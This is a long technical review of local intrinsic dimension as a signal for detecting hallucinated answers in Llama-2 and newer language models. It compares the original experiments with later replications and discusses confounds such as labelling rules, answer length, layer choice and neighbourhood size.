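| The Popemobile: 6.72 | 007's Aston Martin DB5: 6.70 | The Black Pearl: 7.86 |
| The Admirable Crichton: 5.41 | Jeeves: 6.43 | The Admirable Bertiel: 7.29 |
| Zip fastener: 6.47 | The sewing machine: 7.49 | Zip PER1: 9.05 |

The completed answer has the highest LID in all five rows, with an average of 7.7, compared with 6.5 for the model's own answers and 5.8 for the correct answers. Yin and colleagues write that these mixed answers "usually" have higher LID than both of the others, but five selected examples can't show how often that holds, and they give no count or average over a larger sample.

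The examples also don't separate mixing from error, because all five completions are wrong. A case where the model receives "James" and correctly adds "Coburn" would be more informative, because the answer would have two authors but still be true. Its LID should be high if mixing raises LID and low if error does.

Some of the completions are also very odd. A person would not normally write "Bertiel" or "PER1" in these places. The model had to continue an opening that it would not have generated itself, and it may have assigned its own continuation a low probability. High LID could then be a sign of improbable text, whether a person or the model wrote it.

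A detector has to catch the model's own wrong answers, and in these examples their LIDs are closer to those of the correct answers than to those of the completions. In the Popemobile example, the wrong answer even has a slightly lower LID than the correct one. If ordinary hallucinations are mixtures, they seem to be much milder than those in the experiment.

The token-by-token values in the same examples also complicate the finding about the end of an answer. LID falls at the last token in all five correct answers, by between 2.8 and 7.2, but it also falls in four of the five wrong answers that the model wrote unaided. The largest fall, from 13.34 to 5.05, is in the wrong answer "John Cusack". The difference between right and wrong answers at the last token may hold on average but is not reliable in individual cases.

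### Human text and machine text

*Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts* (Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues, 2023) found that human text had a higher dimension than machine-written text. In English, human text had a dimension of about 9 to 10, and text from GPT-2, OPT and GPT-3.5 about 8. The gap also appeared in nine other languages, though the values were lower in Chinese and Japanese. This is the opposite of what we might expect if the model's own distribution is more complex than the human one. Yin and colleagues cite this work as the closest to their own but do not discuss the direction of the difference.

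The two studies measure different things. Tulchinskii and colleagues ran texts of about 300 tokens through RoBERTa, a separate language model that reads a finished text as a whole, and estimated the dimension of each text's token cloud. LID instead compares the last tokens of different answers.

Their main estimator is also different. It finds the shortest network of lines that connects a random subset of the points, and measures how the total length of the network grows as the subset gets larger. For points on a line segment, adding more points leaves the total length almost unchanged. In a square, doubling the number of points multiplies the length by about 1.41. In $d$ dimensions, the length grows as $n^{(d-1)/d}$, where $n$ is the number of points. A straight line fitted to the logarithms has slope $\kappa = 1 - 1/d$, which gives

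$$d = \frac{1}{1-\kappa}$$

For example, a slope of 0.875 means a dimension of 8, and a slope of 0.9 means a dimension of 10. Because small differences in slope change the dimension this much, the procedure repeats the sampling several times and averages the results.

But the choice of estimator does not explain the conflict. When Tulchinskii and colleagues applied the maximum-likelihood estimator to the same token clouds, it separated human from machine text about as well as the network method did. The average AUROC across the ten languages was 0.80 for maximum likelihood and 0.78 for the network method.

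A more likely explanation is that the dimension of a token cloud depends on how varied the text is. Among the artificial texts that Tulchinskii and colleagues built, a single repeated token gave the lowest dimension and random tokens gave the highest. Generators running at high temperature, which pick improbable words more often, produced text with a higher average dimension than human writing. Whether machine text has a higher or lower dimension than human text therefore depends partly on the sampling settings. The gap may also depend on how new the model is. *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (Pedashenko, Kushnareva and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which the gap shrinks for newer models.

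The two findings therefore don't directly contradict each other. A text can have a simple token cloud and still end in a state that stands apart from the final states of other texts. But the mixing hypothesis depends on the model's own distribution being the more complex one, and the work on machine-written text gives no reason to think it is.

### Are hallucinations outliers?

A point that stands apart from its neighbours gets a high LID, so the method might detect false answers because they are unusual, whether or not they involve a mixture of distributions.

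The simplest version of this explanation is that most answers are right, so unusual ones tend to be wrong. Results on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require several facts, are evidence against it. Under Yin and colleagues' labelling rule, Llama-2-7B answered only 26 per cent of these questions correctly, so most answers in the reference set were wrong.

If LID were simply higher for whichever kind of answer was rarer, the correct answers would have had higher LID and the AUROC would have been below 0.5. The AUROC was 0.708 in the runs without worked examples.

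Another version of the outlier explanation is consistent with this result. Right answers might lie close together even when they are the minority, while wrong answers scatter around them. Suppose 26 right answers are all at distance 1 from one another. Each of 74 wrong answers lies at distance 3 from that cluster, in its own perpendicular direction, so the wrong answers are about 4.24 from one another. If we use all 99 other points as neighbours, the maximum-likelihood formula gives a dimension of about 3.6 for a right answer and 10.9 for a wrong one, even though wrong answers are the majority.

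It is not obvious why right answers to unrelated questions should lie close together. Perhaps the last hidden state represents how confident the model is in its answer as well as what the answer is about, but this is speculation.

TwoNN results give some support to the idea that wrong answers scatter. TwoNN produces one dimension for a whole set of points, so Yin and colleagues presumably ran it on right and wrong answers separately. On TriviaQA it gave 10.1 for right answers and 15.5 for wrong ones. On CoQA, a dataset of questions about a given passage, the gap was smaller, with 16.2 for right answers and 17.8 for wrong ones. If the two groups were separate, the wrong answers spread in more directions among themselves than the right answers did.

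This makes the outlier explanation similar to the argument that guesses add extra directions, since both rely on the idea that there are more ways to be wrong than to be right. They differ in whether the detector needs to estimate dimension. A simple test could score each answer by its distance from the average hidden state, or by its average distance to its neighbours. If these scores worked as well as LID, unusualness would be enough to explain the result. Yin and colleagues do not include such a score among their baselines.

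### Does LID track surprise?

The odd completions in the half-answer test suggest that LID might measure how improbable a text is. A token's surprisal is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so a token with probability 0.5 has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 has a surprisal of 4.6.

Viswanathan and colleagues compared the average surprisal of each passage with the dimension of its token cloud. In all four models they tested, including Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, passages with higher surprisal tended to have higher dimension. The correlation was already present in the early layers, long before the model computes its probabilities.

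The proposed explanation starts at the last layer, with the vocabulary scores that softmax turns into probabilities. The linear map from hidden states to these scores hardly changes the dimension. In Llama 3 8B, the logarithms of the dimension before and after the map had a correlation of 0.98. If the scores can vary in more directions, the model can spread its probability over more words, which raises the entropy. Averaged over a long text, the entropy is close to the surprisal.

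A simplified case shows how entropy could grow with dimension. If every way of dividing the probability among $D$ words is equally likely, the expected entropy is

$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \dots + \frac{1}{D} - 1 \approx \log D - 0.42$$

This gives about 1.93 for 10 words and 2.60 for 20. Real probabilities do not follow such a simple pattern. In Llama 3 8B, the measured correlation between the dimension of the scores and the entropy was 0.6.

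Pedashenko and colleagues, by contrast, found that the dimension of a text's token cloud correlates with the model's total prediction loss (the summed surprisal), but only weakly once the loss is divided by the text's length. They also argue that dimension and entropy need not, in principle, rise and fall together, because dimension depends only on how the hidden states are arranged, while entropy also depends on where the vocabulary words lie in relation to them. For example, a state near many synonyms has high entropy because several words fit equally well, even if the arrangement of the states is simple.

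Length can't explain the correlation in the earlier study, because Viswanathan and colleagues used passages of equal length and averaged the surprisal over tokens. The two groups used different texts, models and estimators, and any of these differences could explain the disagreement. Both groups measured token clouds, so neither result transfers directly to LID.

If LID only tracked surprise, it would miss the same confident errors that uncertainty measures miss. Yin and colleagues compare the accuracy of LID with that of several entropy measures but do not report how strongly the scores correlate on the same answers. That correlation, or a test of LID among answers with similar probabilities, would help show whether LID tracks more than surprise.

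### Genre and style

Style can also change a text's dimension without changing whether the text is true. Pedashenko and colleagues measured the dimension of token clouds for a large collection of texts. Scientific and technical writing averaged 7.5 to 8, news and encyclopedia articles 8 to 9, and essays, opinion and fiction 9 to 10.5. The order was nearly the same with three different language models. These results conflict with those of Tulchinskii and colleagues, who had reported stable values across genres.

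Vocabulary explains the order of these genres better than truth does. Dimension rose with the variety of words in a text and fell when neighbouring sentences repeated the same words, as they often do in scientific prose. The low dimension of science and the high dimension of fiction also fit the idea that truth has a low dimension, but opinion and informal explanation have high values too, although they need not be false.

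Pedashenko and colleagues also changed style directly by having Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite 40 human texts in various styles. More personal, emotional or narrative styles raised the average dimension to between about 8.9 and 9.6. Formal and academic styles raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. The evidence that a more personal, emotional or narrative style raises dimension is therefore stronger than the evidence that a more formal style lowers it.

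These texts had at least 150 tokens, and a trivia answer may have only three or four, but right and wrong answers can still differ in form. In the half-answer examples, most reference answers are bare names, while one of the model's wrong answers is the longer phrase "1970s Celtic manager Jock Stein". Such differences could explain part of the gap between reference answers and model answers in the position test. The detection experiments reduce this problem by using only the model's answers, but a model may still phrase an answer differently when it is guessing. Comparing right and wrong answers of the same length and form would show how much of the signal remains.

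### Evidence from image models

Yin and colleagues cite a precedent from image classification. Ma and colleagues (2018) used differences in LID to characterise adversarial images, which an attacker has altered to make a classifier mislabel them.

Diffusion models, which generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step, provide a more recent parallel. Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, studied structural errors such as hands with six fingers. They estimated LID from the model's error in predicting noise added to an image, without using neighbours, and found that faulty images tended to have higher values. The signal was modest on four datasets, even at noise levels chosen for good performance, with AUROCs of 0.57 for animal faces, 0.60 for human faces, 0.61 for simple shapes and 0.66 for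 handwritten digits. Changing the generation process to lower the estimated LID cut the share of faulty hands from 29.3 to 9.0 per cent. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it does not show that dimension is the cause, because by their own analysis the change also pushes images towards the most probable ones, which would be expected to reduce errors if faulty images were simply outliers. In a large text-to-image model, they could not find one setting that worked for every image, and they suggest that a faulty hand on a plain background might have the same LID as a correct hand on a complicated one.

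## The original experiments on Llama-2

Yin and colleagues posted their detector as a preprint in February 2024 and published it at the International Conference on Machine Learning that July. In the preprint's main experiments, LID separated right answers from wrong ones better, on average, than three entropy measures, P(True) and a trained probe. LID did worse in later tests by Wang and colleagues, with average AUROCs of only 0.53 and 0.56 on two newer models.

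### Questions, models and labels

Yin and colleagues tested the 7-billion and 13-billion parameter versions of Llama-2 on 2,000 questions from each of four datasets. The models had to answer TriviaQA and HotpotQA questions from memory, such as who directed *The Cable Guy* or which of two films came first. CoQA and TydiQA questions came with a passage to read first. One TydiQA passage describes the Kingdom of Aksum, and the question is when it ended.

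The main labelling rule counted an answer as correct if its ROUGE-L score was at least 0.5. By this rule, the 7B model answered 66 per cent of the TriviaQA questions correctly, 57 per cent of CoQA, 44 per cent of TydiQA and 26 per cent of HotpotQA. The 13B model scored five to seven percentage points higher on each. Wrong answers were the minority in some datasets and the majority in others, which makes the test better than if all four had similar error rates.

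Yin and colleagues used 500 neighbours for every LID estimate. For the entropy measures, they sampled ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.5. They trained SAPLMA separately for each dataset on 3,000 labelled examples, half of them truthful.

### Results without worked examples

In the main comparison, the prompt contained a short instruction, the question and, for CoQA and TydiQA, the passage. The table gives each detector's AUROC, averaged over the four datasets.

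| Detector | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-13B |
|---|---|---|
| LID-GeoMLE | 0.746 | 0.764 |
| LID-MLE | 0.737 | 0.751 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.694 | 0.736 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.664 | 0.702 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.663 | 0.716 |
| SAPLMA | 0.614 | 0.618 |
| P(True) | 0.540 | 0.576 |

LID-GeoMLE scored highest on every dataset with both models. The plain estimate, LID-MLE, also beat every baseline in seven of the eight cases, so most of the lead does not depend on the correction for curvature and density.

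Yin and colleagues describe the improvement over uncertainty methods as 8 per cent, which is a relative gain, not a rise of 0.08 in AUROC. On TriviaQA with the 7B model, LID-GeoMLE scored 0.771 and semantic entropy 0.718, a difference of 0.053, or about 7.4 per cent of the lower score. The average lead across the four datasets is 0.052 for the 7B model and 0.028 for the 13B model.

Semantic entropy was not always the strongest uncertainty measure. On CoQA with the 7B model, it scored 0.690, while length-normalised entropy scored 0.725. LID-GeoMLE's average lead over the best entropy measure on each dataset is 0.043 for the 7B model and 0.017 for the 13B model. This comparison is slightly unfair to LID, since someone choosing a detector wouldn't know in advance which entropy measure would do best.

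The preprint gives no error bars for these scores. A standard approximation gives a standard error of about 0.01 for an AUROC near 0.77 measured on 2,000 answers. The leads on the 7B model are too large to be due to chance. Any single lead on the 13B model could be due to chance, though all four are in the same direction.

Even the best of these scores leaves a lot of overlap between right and wrong answers. If the LIDs in both groups followed bell curves of the same width, an AUROC of 0.771 would put their averages only about one standard deviation apart. In a separate check on 1,000 samples, the average LID-GeoMLE was 8.7 for right answers and 12.0 for wrong ones on TriviaQA, and 14.0 and 16.1 on CoQA. Wrong answers on TriviaQA therefore had a lower average LID than right answers on CoQA, so no single cut-off would suit both datasets.

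Two of the baselines were weak. P(True) scored 0.471 on TriviaQA and 0.444 on HotpotQA with the 7B model, which is worse than guessing. SAPLMA's average of 0.614 is low for a probe trained on labels from the same dataset, and later studies got much better results from trained probes. The margin over semantic entropy is therefore more informative than the margins over these two baselines.

Yin and colleagues took SAPLMA's scores as a sign that a direction separating truth from falsehood can be hard to find. They also plotted the hidden states with t-SNE, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions while trying to keep near neighbours together. Right and wrong answers formed vague clusters on CoQA and TydiQA and no clear clusters on TriviaQA or HotpotQA. A two-dimensional plot can lose a difference that exists in 4,096 dimensions, so the lack of clear clusters is weak evidence that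 no such direction exists. It is also slight evidence against the idea that right answers to HotpotQA questions form one tight group with the wrong ones scattered around it, because t-SNE usually shows such a group.

### Results with five worked examples

Yin and colleagues also ran TriviaQA and HotpotQA with five solved questions in the prompt before the real one. They did not do this for CoQA and TydiQA, where the passages already make the prompts long. The examples helped semantic entropy much more than they helped LID.

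| Model and dataset | LID-GeoMLE, no examples | LID-GeoMLE, five examples | Semantic entropy, no examples | Semantic entropy, five examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, TriviaQA | 0.771 | 0.791 | 0.718 | 0.781 |
| 7B, HotpotQA | 0.708 | 0.729 | 0.664 | 0.728 |
| 13B, TriviaQA | 0.775 | 0.793 | 0.736 | 0.786 |
| 13B, HotpotQA | 0.749 | 0.769 | 0.708 | 0.781 |

LID-GeoMLE gained about 0.02 in each row, while semantic entropy gained between 0.05 and 0.07. This cut LID-GeoMLE's lead to 0.01 or less in three rows and put semantic entropy ahead by 0.012 in the fourth. With five examples, both methods average about 0.77 over the four rows. The headline averages leave these runs out, so they come from the condition where LID has its largest advantage.

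Yin and colleagues present the contrast as a strength, since LID depends less on how the user writes the prompt. That is fair, and it matters when no solved examples are available. But when they are, adding them to the prompt is an easy way to improve semantic entropy, and LID then offers little further gain in accuracy. It still requires less computation, because it uses one answer per question instead of ten.

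They do not investigate why the examples help semantic entropy so much. One possibility is that, without examples to show the expected form of answer, some of the model's ten samples are bare names and others are rambling sentences, which would make grouping them by meaning less reliable. This would affect LID less because it scores a single answer.

### Changing the rule for a right answer

Yin and colleagues repeated part of the comparison for the 7B model on CoQA and TriviaQA, using two other labelling rules: a ROUGE-L threshold of 0.3 and the entailment check.

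The scores changed only slightly. On TriviaQA without examples, LID-GeoMLE scored 0.771 under the main rule, 0.784 with the lower threshold and 0.781 with entailment. On CoQA, its score fell from 0.767 to 0.756 with the lower threshold and 0.735 with entailment. Semantic entropy's score also fell on CoQA, so LID-GeoMLE's lead stayed at 0.07 to 0.08.

These runs included another uncertainty measure, SAR, which gives more weight to the tokens that matter most for an answer's meaning. SAR scored higher than semantic entropy in every case. With entailment labels on TriviaQA, it scored 0.758 without examples, only 0.023 behind LID-GeoMLE. With five examples, LID-GeoMLE led SAR by 0.006 or 0.007, depending on the rule. LID-MLE lost its lead with five examples, scoring 0.783 under the lower threshold, behind SAR at 0.795 and semantic entropy at 0.791.

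On CoQA, length-normalised entropy was the best baseline under the main rule, scoring 0.725, but Yin and colleagues left it out of the runs with other rules. LID-GeoMLE scored 0.735 with entailment labels, so it's unclear how much of its lead over the best baseline would remain with those labels.

ROUGE-L marks long answers wrong, and the entailment rule could do the same. The rule tests whether the model's answer follows from the reference, which is often just a name. "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford" does not strictly follow from "Hartford", because it adds information, so a strict entailment model could reject it. Yin and colleagues did not include answer length as a baseline, which would have helped show whether length explains part of LID's score.

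### The number of neighbours

AUROC rose as the number of neighbours, $T$, approached the size of the reference set. This is awkward for a measure described as local, and Yin and colleagues warn that too many neighbours would break the method's assumptions. About 200 neighbours were enough to match or beat the best entropy measure. The main experiments used 500, which was not the most favourable setting, so the main scores do not come from choosing the best $T$ after seeing the results.

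Lower random error can explain little of the rise beyond a few hundred neighbours. With 500 neighbours, the standard error for an LID of 12 is already only about 0.5, while the average LIDs of right and wrong answers on TriviaQA differ by roughly 3.

Rewriting the maximum-likelihood formula makes it easier to see what the score measures when the neighbourhood is very large. An average of logarithms is the logarithm of a geometric mean, so

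$$\hat m = \frac{1}{\log(Q_T/\bar Q)}, \qquad \bar Q = (Q_1 Q_2 \cdots Q_{T-1})^{1/(T-1)}$$

Here $\bar Q$ is a typical distance to the neighbours inside the ball, and $Q_T$ is the distance to the outermost one. When $T$ is nearly $n$, the formula compares an answer's typical distance from all the other answers with its distance from the farthest one. At an LID of 8.7, the typical distance is 89 per cent of the largest, and at an LID of 12.0 it is 92 per cent.

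If half of the other answers lie at distance 8 from a given answer and half at distance 10, its LID is about 9. If the distances are 9 and 10, its LID is about 19. At this scale, LID is high when an answer is almost equally far from all the others, and it falls as some of them become distinctly closer than the rest. LID depends only on the ratios between distances, so a high value does not necessarily mean that an answer is far away.

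If a dataset contains an extremely unusual answer, that answer may be the farthest neighbour of nearly all the others, at about the same distance from each. $Q_T$ is then almost constant, so LID would rank answers only by $\bar Q$, the typical distance to the other answers, exactly as a simple outlier detector would.

The connection with outlier detection is well known in work on images. *SupLID* (2025), which uses LID to find unfamiliar objects in images, notes that LID draws on the same information as many distance-based outlier detectors. Unlike them, LID has the advantage of adapting to regions where the data have more or fewer dimensions. It loses most of this advantage when the neighbourhood contains nearly the whole dataset. The rise in AUROC with $T$ therefore suggests that the useful signal is an answer's position relative to the whole set of answers.

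### LID during instruction tuning

Another experiment shows why an average LID can't be used to compare models. Yin and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model to follow instructions, using 756 tasks with 200 examples each. They trained it for 3,000 steps and, every 300 steps, measured accuracy and summed LID on 1,000 questions from each of TriviaQA and TydiQA.

Accuracy improved during training, particularly on TydiQA, and LID tended to rise with it. Both also dipped at steps 600 and 1,800 on TriviaQA and at step 1,800 on TydiQA. Yin and colleagues suggest that LID could help choose which saved version of a model to keep. Ten measurements from one training run are weak evidence for that, especially since LID fluctuated considerably on TriviaQA.

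Within one version of the model, right answers have lower LID than wrong ones, but the overall LID rose as fine-tuning made more answers right. Both can be true because fine-tuning changes the hidden states of all answers, and training on many different tasks may spread them in more directions. A cut-off chosen before fine-tuning could therefore flag more answers afterwards, even though fewer of them were wrong. Anyone using the detector would have to set the cut-off again after each update to the model.

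### Limits of the experiments

All the detection scores come from one model family, Llama-2. Yin and colleagues mention similar observations in preliminary tests on the first Llama and on OPT, an older family from Meta, but they report no figures. It is also unclear how LID would do on stronger models. Moving from 7B to 13B raised semantic entropy's average by 0.042 and LID-GeoMLE's by only 0.018, so LID-GeoMLE's lead shrank, as it did with a better prompt. Two model sizes are too few to establish a trend.

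The four datasets are not fully independent tests either, because Yin and colleagues used them to develop their rule for choosing a layer. However, they found that using neighbours from a different dataset reduced accuracy only slightly, which makes it less likely that the method works only when the reference answers closely match the questions.

All the text was in English, including the questions from TydiQA, a multilingual dataset. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and call for tests in other languages and on tasks besides question answering. Most of the answers were short, often just a name or a phrase, so the hidden state at the last token came soon after the relevant fact. In a biography of several paragraphs, one wrong date might come hundreds of tokens before the end. The method would still give the whole text a single score, and the experiments provide no evidence that this score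 would reflect the error.

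## Later tests by other groups on newer models

Wang and colleagues published the largest independent test of LID at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. LID scored close to chance on both models they used, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3. Its AUROC on TriviaQA was 0.499 for the Llama model and 0.497 for the Mistral model. Yin and colleagues had reported 0.771 on the same dataset for Llama-2-7B.

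The two experiments differ in their models, labels, form of answers and possibly estimator settings. Wang and colleagues did not investigate which difference matters, because LID was only a baseline in their study of trained probes. Their other results make some explanations more likely than others.

### Close to chance on five datasets

Three of the five question-answering datasets, CoQA, HotpotQA and TriviaQA, also appeared in the original experiments. The other two, SQuAD and PsiLoQA, give the model a passage to read. Each test set had between 7,405 and 10,000 questions, up from 2,000 in the original. The model was prompted to answer as briefly as possible and wrote one answer of at most 30 tokens, at a temperature of 0.1, where sampling nearly always picks the most probable token.

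The table gives LID's AUROC for whole answers and for answers cut after their first sentence.

| Dataset | Llama, whole | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoQA | 0.506 | 0.554 | 0.527 | 0.529 |
| SQuAD | 0.528 | 0.573 | 0.569 | 0.578 |
| HotpotQA | 0.517 | 0.571 | 0.552 | 0.559 |
| TriviaQA | 0.499 | 0.555 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| PsiLoQA | 0.599 | 0.665 | 0.645 | 0.660 |
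| Average | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |

With 10,000 answers, an AUROC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.006. The TriviaQA scores for whole answers are therefore indistinguishable from guessing, while the PsiLoQA scores show a real but modest signal. On whole Llama answers to PsiLoQA, LID did much better than predictive entropy (0.360) and about as well as semantic entropy (0.608).

A reversed sign can't explain the drop on TriviaQA, since it would have turned 0.771 into 0.229. Probes trained on hidden states from the same answers averaged 0.725 on Llama and 0.853 on Mistral, so the newer models still encode whether an answer is right. Wang and colleagues thank Fan Yin, the first author of the original paper, for discussions, which makes a serious misreading of the method less likely, though they don't say whether the discussions covered the LID baseline.

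### Rambling answers

Llama often kept writing after it had answered, while Mistral usually stopped after one sentence. When asked whether Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality, Llama answered no, then described both as American and concluded yes. When asked which corner of Missouri a radio station is in, it named the Ozark Mountains and repeated itself until the 30-token limit cut it off at the word "of". The hidden state at that "of" comes from an unfinished repetition, so there is little reason to expect its neighbours to indicate whether the answer was right.

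Keeping only the first sentence removes most of this material. A simple program finds the end of that sentence by looking for a full stop that isn't part of a decimal, an abbreviation, an initial or an ellipsis. The program also shortens the ten sampled answers that EigenScore and the entropy measures use.

If rambling caused LID's low scores, truncation should restore them. The table shows how four detectors changed, averaged over the five datasets.

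| Detector | Llama, whole | Llama, first sentence | Mistral, whole | Mistral, first sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.550 | 0.776 | 0.714 | 0.740 |
| Predictive entropy | 0.582 | 0.764 | 0.674 | 0.756 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.531 | 0.749 | 0.656 | 0.658 |
| LID | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.558 | 0.563 |

On whole Llama answers, LID and semantic entropy scored about the same, so that comparison alone is no evidence that LID is the worse detector. Truncating the answers raised semantic entropy's score by 0.218 and LID's by only 0.054. On TriviaQA, truncation closed about a fifth of the gap between LID's score on Llama and its original score of 0.771.

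The Mistral results are stronger evidence against rambling as the main cause, because Mistral's answers were already short and LID was weak both before and after truncation. Truncation did raise predictive entropy's score by 0.08, presumably because predictive entropy uses answers sampled at a temperature of 1.0, which are more likely to ramble than the single low-temperature answer used for LID.

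Wang and colleagues also measured how truncation changed the arrangement of Llama's hidden states at the layers they had chosen for their probes. One measure, the silhouette score, compares each point's distance to its own group with its distance to the other group. It runs from −1 to 1 and is near zero when the groups overlap. Truncation raised the score for right and wrong answers from 0.006 to 0.101 on TriviaQA and from 0.012 to 0.261 on PsiLoQA, but left it near zero on HotpotQA. The intrinsic dimension of the whole set of states changed little.

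Truncation therefore separated the states of right and wrong answers on most datasets but had little effect on how many directions the states spread in, which may be why it helped LID so little. LID did best on PsiLoQA, where the two groups separated most clearly. But it reached only 0.555 on TriviaQA, where the groups had also moved apart, which suggests that right and wrong answers there differ more in location than in local dimension.

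### Labels and answer length

Yin and colleagues labelled answers by word overlap, whereas Wang and colleagues used exact matching followed by a judging model. *The Illusion of Progress*, a 2025 EMNLP paper, examined how much such a change in labelling matters. It covers the same two models as Wang and colleagues, but not LID.

The experiment used 11,602 questions from TriviaQA, SQuAD and NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches. It scored six detectors twice, once against ROUGE-L labels with a threshold of 0.3 and once against verdicts from GPT-4o-mini. To check the labels, three people assessed each of 200 Mistral answers, chosen to include many on which the two methods disagreed. Each method flagged 96 per cent of the answers that people considered wrong. But people agreed with only 40 per cent of the "wrong" labels from ROUGE-L, compared with 74 per cent of those from GPT-4o-mini.

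These figures overstate the problem for ordinary answers because of how the sample was chosen. Over the full datasets, ROUGE-L scores separated the answers that the judge labeled right and wrong with an AUROC of 0.878 for Llama and 0.825 for Mistral. This agreement is fairly good, but there are still enough errors to change the results for some detectors.

The next table gives averages over the three datasets, without worked examples. Perplexity is high when the model assigns low probabilities to the tokens of its answer. eRank adapts the effective-rank formula behind RankMe into a detection score. It is the closest of the six scores to a dimension estimate.

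| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| eRank | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |
| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |

On Llama, eRank was the best of these four detectors with ROUGE-L labels and the worst with the judge's labels. On Mistral it ranked third with both, but its score was 0.154 lower with the judge's labels. Perplexity had the largest single drop, from 0.852 to 0.584 with Mistral on NQ-Open. The paper reports this as 45.9 per cent by dividing the drop by the new score, but it is 31 per cent of the old score.

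Answer length explains much of the disagreement. Wrong answers tended to be longer even with the judge's labels, and answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the ROUGE-L threshold whether or not they were right. This favours detectors whose scores track length. EigenScore's correlation with length was 0.83 on Llama and 0.89 on Mistral, eRank's was 0.76 and 0.80, and semantic entropy's was only 0.44 and 0.63.

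A further experiment duplicated sentences in Mistral's answers without changing their facts. After four repetitions, the measured AUROC rose from 0.852 to 0.964 on NQ-Open and from 0.843 to 0.919 on TriviaQA. In another test, which used the judge's labels and prompts with five worked examples, the number of tokens in an answer alone detected hallucinations about as well as eRank. Length scored 0.671 on Llama and 0.693 on Mistral, while eRank scored 0.678 and 0.697.

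LID could have had the same advantage in the original experiments, because Yin and colleagues tested a hidden-state measure against ROUGE-L labels without a length baseline. On the three datasets that both groups used, Yin and colleagues' LID-GeoMLE averaged 0.749 with Llama-2-7B, while LID in the later tests averaged 0.560 on Llama and 0.526 on Mistral after truncation. EigenScore fell by an average of 0.161 on Mistral, the largest fall in the table except for perplexity's. A fall that large would explain most of the difference between the two sets of LID results. The smaller falls on Llama (0.077 for EigenScore and 0.127 for eRank) would explain roughly half.

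Two of the original results are evidence against this explanation. LID-GeoMLE kept its score on TriviaQA when Yin and colleagues replaced ROUGE-L with an entailment check, though a strict entailment model can also reject long answers. Its score also rose slightly when they added five worked examples. Such examples make answers more uniform in form, and in *The Illusion of Progress* they reduced the disagreement between the two sets of labels, so a score that depended mainly on form should have fallen. But adding examples lowered eRank's ROUGE-L score on Llama and raised it on Mistral, so this test isn't decisive.

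LID does not seem to vary much with length in the newer experiment. For Mistral on TriviaQA, length alone scored 0.729 in *The Illusion of Progress*, with worked examples, while LID scored 0.497 in the test by Wang and colleagues, without them. If LID had risen strongly with length, it should have scored higher. Length could still explain the original result, but only if LID was much more strongly related to length in Llama-2 than in Mistral.

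Errors by the judge probably don't explain LID's low scores. With the same kind of label, semantic entropy reached 0.815 for Llama on TriviaQA after truncation. *The Illusion of Progress*, by a different group using different prompts and questions, reports a similar 0.832 for the same model and dataset. If LID were a strong signal, it should also have scored well with these labels.

LID has not been scored under both sets of labels on the same answers. Wang and colleagues could do this just by relabelling their existing answers with ROUGE-L. If LID's score then rose to 0.7 or more, labelling would be the main cause of the gap, and if it stayed near 0.55, labelling would matter little.

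### Layer choice, neighbours and the estimator

Wang and colleagues followed Yin and colleagues' original rule, which selects the layer just after the one with the highest LID. Yin and colleagues derived the rule from Llama-2, where LID peaks in the middle layers and then declines. In the newer models, the intrinsic dimension of the whole dataset often has a second, higher peak near the output. The rule could therefore easily select a late layer that is poorly suited to detection, although Wang and colleagues measured these peaks with TwoNN, and LID may peak elsewhere.

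They report a relatively large difference in AUROC between the layer that the rule selected for LID and the best layer, so some of LID's weakness is due to layer choice rather than the score itself. However, finding the best layer requires labels, so a user without them couldn't recover that loss. EigenScore, which they computed at the middle layer, also lost a relatively large amount of AUROC from its layer choice, but it still averaged 0.776 on truncated Llama answers.

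Their paper does not state how many neighbours they used, how large the reference set was or whether they corrected for curvature and density. The correction can't explain much of any difference from the original results, since LID-MLE, which lacks it, scored 0.754 on TriviaQA in the original experiments, only 0.017 less than LID-GeoMLE. The number of neighbours could matter more, because detection on Llama-2 improved as Yin and colleagues added neighbours.

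By a rough calculation, the random error from using only 20 neighbours would by itself lower the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.771 to about 0.71, still far above 0.5. In the original sanity check, the average LIDs of right and wrong answers differed by about 3.3. If each group follows a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.771 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3.1 within each group. With 20 neighbours, the standard error for an LID of 12 is $12/\sqrt{17}$, or about 2.9. Adding this error raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{3.1^2 + 2.9^2} \approx 4.3$, which gives the lower AUROC.

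A small neighbourhood also changes what the score measures. If LID worked on Llama-2 because it compared each answer with a large share of the dataset, an estimate from the nearest 20 answers could lose that signal. Even 500 neighbours would cover only 5 per cent of a reference set of 10,000, compared with 25 per cent in the original study. A run on the newer models with 500 neighbours and 2,000 reference answers would test whether that share matters.

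The estimator may also behave differently on the hidden states of different models. Tempczyk et al. (2026), in *Why We Need New Benchmarks for Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, found that accuracy on simple shapes does not carry over to other kinds of data, and that the best current methods fail when a test targets particular properties of a shape. Yin and colleagues checked their estimates only on spheres and normal distributions, which is weak evidence that the estimates rank a new model's answers correctly.

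### Instruction tuning

The original experiments used base versions of Llama-2, which were trained only to continue text. Both newer models were also trained to follow instructions. Yin and colleagues found that this kind of training raises LID overall, but did not report whether it changes how well LID detects hallucinations. Wang and colleagues tested probes, but not LID, on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B.

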